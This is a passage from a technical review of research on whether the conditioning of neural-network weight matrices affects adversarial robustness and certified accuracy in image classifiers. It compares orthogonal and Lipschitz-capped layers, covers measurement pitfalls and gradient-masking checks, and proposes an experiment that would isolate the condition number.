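Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*. They put seven types of layer into the same convolutional architecture, with the same loss and MaxMin activations, and trained each network for 24 hours on one GPU. For each combination of layer type, network size and dataset, they chose the learning rate and weight decay from 16 trial runs.

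BCOP, Cayley, LOT and SOC are methods for making a convolution orthogonal. AOL is the column-rescaling method of Prach and Lampert. CPL is a residual layer that computes

x − (2/σ_max²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

where σ_max is the largest singular value of W. SLL is a variant that uses AOL's rescaling. CPL always satisfies the cap but can be very badly conditioned. If W is diag(1, 0.71) and both units are active, the layer reverses the first direction and almost erases the second.

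These are the certified accuracies at radius 36/255:

| Layer | Type | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, medium | CIFAR-100, medium | Tiny ImageNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | orthogonal | 62.9% | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| LOT | orthogonal | 64.6% | 58.7% | 29.6% | 18.1% |
| Cayley | orthogonal | 61.1% | 61.0% | 30.5% | 19.3% |
| BCOP | orthogonal | 59.3% | 60.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| CPL | capped | 64.2% | 65.1% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
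| SLL | capped | 62.0% | 62.8% | 29.9% | 17.7% |
| AOL | capped | 60.8% | 61.0% | 31.4% | 21.0% |

Orthogonal layers do not win consistently. SOC is the best medium-sized network on all three datasets, but a capped layer comes second each time. Among the medium networks on CIFAR-10, the orthogonal layers average 61.6% and the capped ones 63.0%, while the orthogonal layers differ from each other by up to 7.6 points. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, CPL reached 82.4% and the best orthogonal layer 80.1%. (LOT's drop from small to medium on CIFAR-10 is probably due to the time limit, since it is one of the slowest methods to train.)

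Prach and colleagues explain the ranking by how easily each layer can pass its input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC contain residual connections and generally did best. AOL and LOT, which start training as the identity, came next. BCOP and Cayley have neither property and ranked below them. The researchers also looked for vanishing gradients in the capped layers, which the ten-layer example above would suggest, and found no sign of them.

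One reason may be that the capped layers do not stay badly conditioned. According to Hu and colleagues, experiments show that AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. If that happened here too, the table compares perfectly conditioned networks with almost perfectly conditioned ones. That comparison is good evidence that *exact* orthogonality adds little, but it does not show how a capped network with a large κ would perform. The drift towards orthogonality also fits the argument about gradients, although AOL's rescaling rule would encourage that drift anyway.

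An earlier paper, *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021), compared Cayley and BCOP layers with methods that orthogonalise only the matrix of filters. It also found little difference between the four best methods after adjusting the networks' Lipschitz bounds, which surprised the researchers.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, tested their own orthogonal layer, BRO, against several others. BRO uses the matrix I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses some directions and leaves the rest unchanged. They swapped only the convolutional layers of one network and trained each version on CIFAR-10 plus four million synthetic images. The table shows the four versions with 12 such layers:

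| Layer | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO (orthogonal) | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| SOC (orthogonal) | 83 million | 86.6% | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| Ordinary convolution with a Lipschitz penalty | 83 million | 86.7% | 78.1% | 54.2% |
| SLL (capped) | 83 million | 85.6% | 76.8% | 53.3% |

The third row is the most informative because its method uses a penalty to limit the layers' Lipschitz constants without requiring orthogonality. The method comes within 0.3 points of BRO at both radii. On CIFAR-100, it trails BRO by 0.2 points at the smaller radius and leads by 0.4 at the larger.

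The certificates for ordinary convolutions need some caution because they depend on an estimate of σ_max. This estimate usually comes from the power method, which repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to find the direction of greatest stretch. Brau and colleagues warn that the method approaches σ_max from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. They also describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in a related certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier rated a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

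Lai and colleagues also measured how much each change contributed to their improvement on ImageNet. Their starting network had 35.3% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A new loss raised this to 36.6%, a change to the downsampling raised it to 37.1%, and replacing the Lipschitz-penalised layers with orthogonal ones then raised it to 37.6%. Orthogonality thus contributed 0.5 of the 2.3 percentage points gained, compared with 1.3 from the new loss.

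*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced CPL, found that normalising the last layer greatly improved every method it compared on CIFAR-100, whether or not the method used orthogonal layers.

### The best certified networks

The strongest certified results come from orthogonal weights. Hu and colleagues update each matrix by multiplying it by another nearly orthogonal matrix, and remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replace convolutions with simple shifts of the image. This requires little enough computation that they can train networks with up to two billion parameters.

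On CIFAR-10 with synthetic data, their largest network has 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, compared with 87.2% and 78.3% for BRO. On ImageNet, a two-billion-parameter network has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, has 22.4% certified accuracy, eight points above the previous best Lipschitz network they list.

Size explains much of this lead. The earlier ImageNet network had only 51 million parameters. At similar sizes and without synthetic data, the new architecture's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.2% at radius 36/255, compared with 70.6% for BRO. Both use orthogonal weights, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of conditioning. Orthogonality makes large networks practical here by providing a tight Lipschitz bound and stable training with low-precision arithmetic. The extra computation is also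 becoming less of an obstacle. *Orthogonium* (2026), a library of orthogonal layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10 without synthetic data, AOL, a capped network, has the highest certified accuracy at one radius, 108/255. It reaches 49.0%, compared with 45.9% for the new architecture, although its clean accuracy is ten points lower. AOL's loss probably explains this result more than its layer does. The loss has a temperature setting that, according to Brau and colleagues, improves certified accuracy at large radii and reduces clean accuracy.

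All these comparisons use certified accuracy, which can understate a network's resistance to real attacks. It should understate it less for orthogonal layers, because they keep the Lipschitz bound tight. A tie on certified accuracy between orthogonal and capped networks therefore gives no reason to expect the orthogonal ones to be more accurate under attack. Perfect conditioning also does not determine accuracy under attack, as the 32-point gap between the Cayley SGD and Projected SGD networks on MNIST showed.

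### What adversarial training does to singular values

Adversarial training produces the networks most robust to attack, but it does not force any weight matrix to be orthogonal. In the 2018 experiments, it raised the MNIST network's largest condition number (κ) about sevenfold. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) instead studied how adversarial training affects the Jacobian of the whole network, in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*.

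They prove that a form of adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the Jacobian's operator norm, the most it can stretch a perturbation. For attacks and outputs measured by Euclidean length, this norm is the largest singular value. The equivalence holds exactly under three conditions:

- The attack maximises the change in the network's scores.
- The perturbations are small enough to stay within one linear region of the network.
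- The attack's step size tends to infinity.

The proof works because PGD then behaves like the power method. Each attack step multiplies the perturbation by the Jacobian and then by its transpose. If the singular values are 10 and 5, one step multiplies the components along the corresponding directions by 100 and 25. Components that start equal have a ratio of 4 to 1 after one step and 1,024 to 1 after five. The attack therefore converges on the direction that the Jacobian stretches most, and training on the resulting perturbations reduces that stretch. Roth and colleagues argue that a one-step attack usually approximates this direction poorly, which would explain why training on FGSM often fails to protect against attacks with more steps.

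One study tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network trained in four ways: normally, adversarially, with a penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value at the training images, and with a penalty on each weight matrix's largest singular value. It set the penalties so that clean accuracy matched that of the adversarially trained network. It then computed the singular values of the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer at 200 test images and their adversarial counterparts.

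Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both reduced the singular values substantially. The two methods also gave equal robustness to ten-step attacks, including in a larger residual network. In all the trained networks, adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the directions of greatest stretch. The penalty on the weight matrices had almost no effect on the singular values and did little to improve robustness.

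These results support an explanation based on maximum stretch near the data but provide little evidence about κ. Roth and colleagues plot the singular values but do not report their ratio, which would stay the same if training shrank them all by the same factor. The results are also consistent with the increase in κ reported in 2018, since a weight matrix can become worse conditioned while the whole network becomes less sensitive around real images.

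The failure of the weight penalty counts against any explanation based on individual matrices, including one based on their σ_max. The penalty may have failed partly because these networks used batch normalisation, which can undo a reduction in the preceding weights. Roth and colleagues give the more general reason that a bound for all inputs also covers regions where no images lie. A good classifier's output may need to change sharply between classes, and penalising that change does not improve robustness at the images themselves.

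*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Muon, an optimiser that replaces each update matrix with a nearly orthogonal one. This makes the updates well-conditioned, but not necessarily the weights. For example, the identity matrix and diag(1, −1) are both orthogonal, but their sum, diag(2, 0), has an infinite κ.

Yan and colleagues prove that Muon with weight decay of strength λ keeps each layer's σ_max below about 1/λ, unless it starts higher. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used λ = 0.0005, so the bound is about 2,000, far too high to guarantee useful robustness. They describe the bound as a limit on unstable growth, not a tight certificate.

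The attack results do not show a clear benefit from Muon's orthogonal updates. The experiments compared Muon with SGD, the standard optimiser for adversarial training, and AdamW, a common alternative, on an 18-layer residual network trained adversarially at ε = 8/255. At each optimiser's best checkpoint, robust accuracy was 45.81% with SGD, 43.86% with Muon and 39.64% with AdamW. At the end of training, it was 43.68% with Muon and 41.73% with SGD. Muon did better on wider residual networks. On vision transformers, it beat AdamW but trailed SGD.

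### Transformers

Controlling a transformer's weight matrices is not enough to limit how much its output changes when its input changes. Its attention layers compare pieces of the input, called tokens, by multiplying them together. How much each token contributes to the output depends on these comparisons, and so on the input as well as the weight matrices.

An attention layer can be extremely sensitive to small input changes even when its weight matrices are perfectly conditioned and do not stretch their inputs. For example, if the three input tokens are the numbers 0, t and −t, and every learned weight is 1, then κ and σ_max are both 1. A tiny change in the first token changes that token's output by (2t² + 1)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 for t = 10 and grows without limit as t increases.

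Transformers usually normalise their tokens, which limits the tokens' size, but Brau and colleagues note that the standard normalisation can amplify changes without limit when a token's entries are nearly equal. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) adds that residual connections make the available bounds on the Lipschitz constant loose, so researchers typically have to change the architecture to control the constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

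A strict Lipschitz bound can greatly reduce accuracy. Newhouse (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept the bound on a small transformer below 2 throughout training and reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text. A 145-million-parameter version with a bound below 10 reached only 21% accuracy on internet text. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* lists SpecFormer, a method for vision transformers that penalises the largest singular values.

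These transformer studies bound or penalise the maximum stretch, σ_max, and none reports κ among its main results. The closest test of κ is still the low-rank vision transformer trained with RobustDLRT, whose penalty does not separate κ from σ_max.

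## Why conditioning is hard to isolate in an experiment

None of these experiments changed κ alone. Part of the difficulty arises before any training or attack, because researchers measure κ in different ways, and the results can differ even for a single layer.

### Two condition numbers for one convolution

*Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) explains that a convolutional layer can be represented by two matrices. The reshaped kernel is the table of filter weights that multiplies each patch of an image, while a much larger matrix turns the entire image into the entire output. Singh and colleagues, Savostianova and colleagues, and the RobustDLRT team all used the reshaped kernel, although a perturbation's effect depends on the larger matrix.

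Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, showed how to quickly compute the singular values of the matrix that represents a whole convolutional layer. With 64 input and 64 output channels and a 32×32 image, that matrix has 65,536 singular values, while the reshaped kernel has 64. For one filter on one channel, the layer's singular values are the magnitudes of the filter's Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly the filter responds to each spatial frequency.

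Take the filter (1, 0.5), which adds half of each value's right-hand neighbour to that value. Apply it to a row of four values, and let the row wrap around so that the last value's neighbour is the first. The layer's matrix has the rows

(1, 0.5, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0.5), (0.5, 0, 0, 1)

With the filter (1, 0.5), the layer multiplies the uniform row (1, 1, 1, 1) by 1.5 and the alternating row (1, −1, 1, −1) by 0.5. Its other two singular values are both about 1.12, so its κ is 3. The reshaped kernel is the one-row matrix [1 0.5], whose pseudo-inverse condition number is 1. With the filter (1, 0.99), the layer's κ would be 199, but the reshaped kernel's would still be 1.

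The reshaped kernel's condition number can also be too high. Suppose two filters take the same row as input, and one copies each value while the other copies its neighbour at a tenth of the strength. The reshaped kernel is diag(1, 0.1), with a κ of 10. But the whole layer outputs both the row and a shifted copy at a tenth of the strength, and their combined length is always √1.01 times the input's length, so the layer's κ is 1. Both convolutional layers in the 2018 study have more output channels than input channels, as this example does, so their published condition numbers could be too high or too low.

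Sedghi and colleagues' method assumes wrap-around edges, but many real layers pad the image with zeros. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proposes a correction for this. In the four-value example, zero padding lowers κ from 3 to about 2.3, though the difference shrinks as the row gets longer. Singular values are even harder to compute for layers that skip positions (a stride above 1). *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports no known practical way to list them all for such layers, and estimates only the largest and smallest by iteration.

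A penalty on reshaped kernels may work well in practice, even if the κ of a reshaped kernel is not the layer's own. When Sedghi and colleagues capped the layers' true singular values during training, a residual network's test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.2% to 5.3%. Capping the reshaped kernels' singular values instead gave the same best accuracy.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and multiplies by a learned factor γ. At test time these numbers are fixed, so the network effectively uses DW instead of the stored matrix W, where D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are each channel's γ divided by its standard deviation.

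Let W be diag(10, 1), let both inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and let every γ be 1. The outputs have standard deviations of 10 and 1, so D is diag(0.1, 1). The effective matrix is therefore the identity, with a κ of 1, even though the stored weights have a κ of 10. Now let W be the identity and give the inputs standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The effective matrix is diag(0.1, 10), with a κ of 100, even though an orthogonality penalty on the stored weights would be zero.

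Merging the normalisation into the weights before computing κ solves the measurement problem, but during training γ can still undo the effect of a penalty on W. Sedghi and colleagues were surprised that capping the singular values still helped in networks with batch normalisation, and describe the interaction between the two as complicated.

### Summaries over layers

A network has one κ per layer, and researchers summarise them differently. Singh and colleagues report the maximum. Savostianova and colleagues plot the product. Baek (2025), in *Chebyshev Moment Regularization (CMR)*, reports the mean in the main experiment, and the median and 90th percentile of κ² in the appendix. The choice can reverse a comparison:

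| Network | Maximum κ | Mean κ | Median κ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine layers with κ = 2, one with κ = 1,000 | 1,000 | 101.8 | 2 | 512,000 |
| Ten layers with κ = 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 billion |

The condition number κ can differ widely between layers of the same network. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* gives the example of a VGG16 network in which unpenalised low-rank training pushed κ above 1,000 in one layer within a few iterations, while another layer's κ was 3.4.

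Tiny singular values cause further disagreement. *The Condition Number as a Scale-Invariant Proxy for Information Encoding* (2025) divides by the smallest nonzero singular value, as the low-rank studies do. By this definition, a matrix with singular values of 1, 0.5 and 10⁻⁹ has a κ of a billion, but rounding the last value to zero, which barely changes the matrix, reduces κ to 2. Any published κ of this kind therefore depends on the threshold below which the software counts a value as zero, and papers seldom mention that threshold.

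This ambiguity lets researchers use the same theory to predict opposite results. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, cites Savostianova and colleagues' bound and argues that low-rank factorisation improves robustness because removing small singular values lowers κ. It reports smaller accuracy drops under attack, as this argument predicts. Savostianova and colleagues, however, argue that low-rank training *raises* κ and damages robustness. Both could be right about κ, since truncating a finished matrix is different from training a low-rank one. But because the theory can explain either outcome, the outcome supports it only if κ is measured independently.

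### What each intervention changes

The next table lists the direct effects of the methods researchers have used to change κ. Further training can alter all of them.

| Intervention | σ_max | σ_min | Frobenius norm | Rank | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty | moves towards 1, usually down | moves towards 1, usually up | moves towards that of an orthogonal matrix | usually the same | same |
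| Singular value clamping, as in CondLR | falls or stays the same | rises or stays the same | changes slightly, either way | fixed in advance | low-rank factors |
| Norm penalty, such as weight decay | falls | falls in proportion | falls | same, though filters can shrink to zero | same |
| Pruning | usually falls, can rise | rises or falls | falls | same or lower, occasionally higher | fewer connections |
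| Low-rank training | often rises | zero; the smallest nonzero value can rise or fall | rises or falls | falls | low-rank factors |

None of the methods in the table changes σ_min alone. Each can also change clean accuracy and the margins, which affect robustness regardless of κ. A norm penalty is a useful control because it doesn't directly change κ.

### When the attack fails instead of the network

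Even a perfect intervention would need a reliable attack. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient that guides an attack is a product of two factors, as Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, set out:

gradient of the loss = (p − y) · J

J is the Jacobian of the scores, p is the vector of the network's class probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is very confident and correct, p is almost equal to y and the gradient is close to zero.

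For two classes with a margin of g, the entries of p − y have size 1/(1 + e^g). At a margin of 10 this is about 0.00005, which is still usable. Multiplying the last layer by 11 raises the margin to 110 and shrinks the entries to about 10⁻⁴⁸, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, as in the defended network that Croce and Hein described. The scaling changes neither the network's decisions nor any layer's κ.

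Gupta and Ajanthan studied binary networks, whose weights can take only two values. These networks seemed surprisingly robust to PGD. The researchers then multiplied the scores by a constant before computing the gradient, which changes no decision, and ran PGD again on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Network | PGD | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 0.00% |
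| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary weights, adversarially trained | 48.73% | 47.17% |

They attribute the failures of ordinary PGD to a poorly conditioned Jacobian or a vanishing p − y, and say their constant makes the Jacobian well-conditioned, meaning that its singular values are close to 1. Multiplying a matrix by a constant cannot change its condition number κ, so the constant corrected only the Jacobian's scale.

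A method that changes conditioning usually also changes the scale of the network's scores, which can bias the experiment in either direction. If an orthogonality penalty shrinks σ_max, the scores may shrink and the gradients become more informative. The penalised network then faces a stronger attack than the ordinary one, and the experiment understates the penalty's benefit. If the penalty instead raises small singular values in layers that were losing the signal, the scores may grow until the gradient vanishes, and the experiment overstates the benefit. Conditioning could also affect the attack more directly. The gradient points mostly along strongly amplified directions, so an attack that follows it may miss an adversarial example that becomes reachable along a weak direction only after some ReLU units switch on or off.

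### Checks for gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that misled the attack. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. They list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
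- An attacker without access to the weights succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

The last sign appears in the 2018 conditioning study, where the network with both adversarial training and the penalty became *more* accurate as ε grew.

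Passing all five checks does not prove that the gradients are sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test. A single check can mislead, as Gupta and Ajanthan's binary ResNet-18 shows. Raising ε made the attack more successful, as it should, but extra attack steps didn't help, and adversarial examples from another network worked better than direct attacks.

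AutoAttack has since become the usual test, and its mix of attacks catches many such failures, but its individual components can still overestimate robustness. On a ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, Gupta and Ajanthan measured 6.32% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 21.45% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. PGD with rescaled scores reduced accuracy to 0.03%. A study of conditioning should therefore run AutoAttack, try rescaled scores and transferred examples, and increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. If the defence includes randomness or a step without a useful gradient, the attack must also account for that. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many random draws to handle randomness, and replaced steps that lacked useful gradients with smooth approximations.

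### Better conditioning can make training succeed

Baek's experiment produced one of the largest changes in κ in this literature. The network had 15 fully connected layers with tanh activations, and the task was MNIST. Ordinary training left it at about 10% accuracy, which is guessing, with a mean κ of about 3,900. Baek then added a penalty called CMR. Its main term is

log σ_max − ½ log(σ_min² + ε)

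which is almost exactly log κ when the small constant ε is negligible (this ε has nothing to do with attack size). Another term smooths the distribution of the remaining singular values. Within five epochs the mean κ fell to 3.4 and accuracy rose to about 86%.

The paper calls this setting "adversarial" because the starting point makes training difficult. The setting does not involve attacks on images. If someone had attacked both networks, the one with CMR would almost certainly have had higher robust accuracy at small ε, because the other had learned nothing.

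The experiment does not isolate κ as the cause of successful training either. Baek started from orthogonal matrices multiplied by 0.06 and describes them as ill-conditioned, but such matrices have a κ of exactly 1. Their problem is their small scale, because tanh barely changes small numbers and fifteen of these layers therefore shrink a signal to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of its size. The large κ must have developed during the failed training, and may be a symptom of the failure. CMR might have made training succeed by making the weights larger. Baek could have tested this by starting ordinary training from unscaled orthogonal matrices.

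The appendix results support the same conclusion. With a standard initialization, ordinary training reached nearly the same accuracy as CMR after 20 epochs, even though its median κ² rose sharply after the fourth epoch. Training could therefore succeed despite large condition numbers when the initial scale was reasonable.

Less extreme versions of this confound are easy to miss. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression* compares RobustDLRT with LoRA, which also trains low-rank factors but doesn't keep their columns perpendicular. With the same penalty strength, RobustDLRT had 94.61% clean accuracy and 78.68% under attack, while LoRA had 88.57% and 73.81%. The paper credits perpendicular columns with the gain in robustness. But both networks kept 83% of their clean accuracy under attack, so the whole gap could come from RobustDLRT having learned the task better.

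Initial weights can affect robustness even when every network trains successfully. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives a robustness bound that depends on the initial weight norm and the number of training epochs. It also reports that longer training can improve clean accuracy while reducing robustness. Networks with different κ should therefore be compared using the same initial weight norm and number of epochs.

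### Weight decay, adversarial training and a constant κ

One way to see how much of robustness has nothing to do with κ is to study a model whose κ cannot change. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This model has a single row of weights, so its pseudo-inverse condition number is always 1. They compared their results with those of Goodfellow and colleagues:

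| Training | Clean error | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' original model | 1.6% | 99% |
| Weight decay, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | about 4% | about 29% |

Robustness varied by 70 percentage points while κ stayed at 1. The explanation lies in the training loss. Let d be an image's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the model misclassifies the image. The loss depends on

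‖w‖ · d

If ‖w‖ is large, an image slightly on the correct side of the boundary already has almost no loss, so training does little to move the boundary further away. Weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small, so correctly classified images continue to influence the boundary. Adversarial training with a Euclidean limit of ε replaces d, the image's distance from the boundary, with d − ε, so an image counts as correct only if it is at least ε from the boundary.

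The FGSM-trained model had an advantage only against the attack it was trained on. Setting a small number of well-chosen pixels to full brightness reduced its accuracy to chance, while the model with weight decay remained reasonably accurate. Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay is the sounder method overall. Their CIFAR-10 results support this only for some kinds of attack. When attacks limited the change to each pixel, Mądry and colleagues' much larger adversarially trained network was more accurate than their small one until the limit, ε, reached about 40/255.

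In one comparison of small convolutional networks, weight decay usually added three to six points of accuracy under 20-step PGD for ε below 16/255. It also reduced some first-layer filters to exactly zero, which makes the ordinary condition number κ of the reshaped kernel infinite. The gain in robustness is therefore evidence against the hypothesis if κ is defined in the ordinary way, but it doesn't settle the question if κ is defined with the pseudo-inverse.

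### An experiment that would isolate κ

A better experiment would write each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ and choose the singular values, the diagonal entries of Σ, in advance. Training would then adjust only U and V, keeping their columns perpendicular and of length 1. Changing Σ would change κ without changing the number of layers, units or trainable weights.

Lowering σ_min alone would also lower the Frobenius norm, but raising the singular values in between can offset this. For a layer with three singular values, (1, 0.707, 0.707) and (1, 0.995, 0.1) have the same σ_max, the same Frobenius norm and full rank, but their condition numbers are 1.4 and 10. A real layer has far more values to adjust, so one could test condition numbers from nearly 1 to 1,000. A parallel set of networks should vary σ_max at fixed κ, to measure how much σ_max, the rival explanation, affects vulnerability under the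 same conditions.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes κ without changing the network's function, so the experiment also has to fix each neuron's scale, which it could do by giving every row of a hidden layer's matrix the same length. This is compatible with controlling the singular values, because a matrix with equally long rows can have any list of singular values. Fully connected layers without batch normalisation would avoid the other measurement problems. Since a σ_max of 1 keeps the scores small, the loss should multiply them by the same fixed constant in every network.

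Lowering σ_min might reduce robustness by making margins smaller, in which case matching the margins would hide a real effect. The researchers should therefore first compare networks with equal clean accuracy and let the margins differ, which measures the total effect of κ. They should then compare images with equal margins to test whether κ matters apart from its effect on margins. Since κ is defined using Euclidean lengths, the attacks should include ones that limit the Euclidean size of the change, as well as the usual ones that limit the change to each pixel.

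Repeated runs are essential because results vary from run to run. RobustDLRT reports a standard deviation of about three points for most of its VGG networks on aerial photographs under the largest one-step attack. With that much variation, reliably detecting a two-point difference would take about 35 runs of each network, while a five-point difference would take only six.

No published study seems to combine these controls. RobustDLRT comes closest among the attack experiments, but σ_max changed along with κ and the attacks were weak. Prach and colleagues controlled σ_max much better, but compared certified accuracy and did not set σ_min to chosen values. Barsbey and colleagues fixed the Frobenius norm and used strong attacks, but let σ_max rise. An experiment that fixed the singular values and used Barsbey and colleagues' attacks would be a modest project on MNIST-sized networks, where 35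 runs per setting are feasible.
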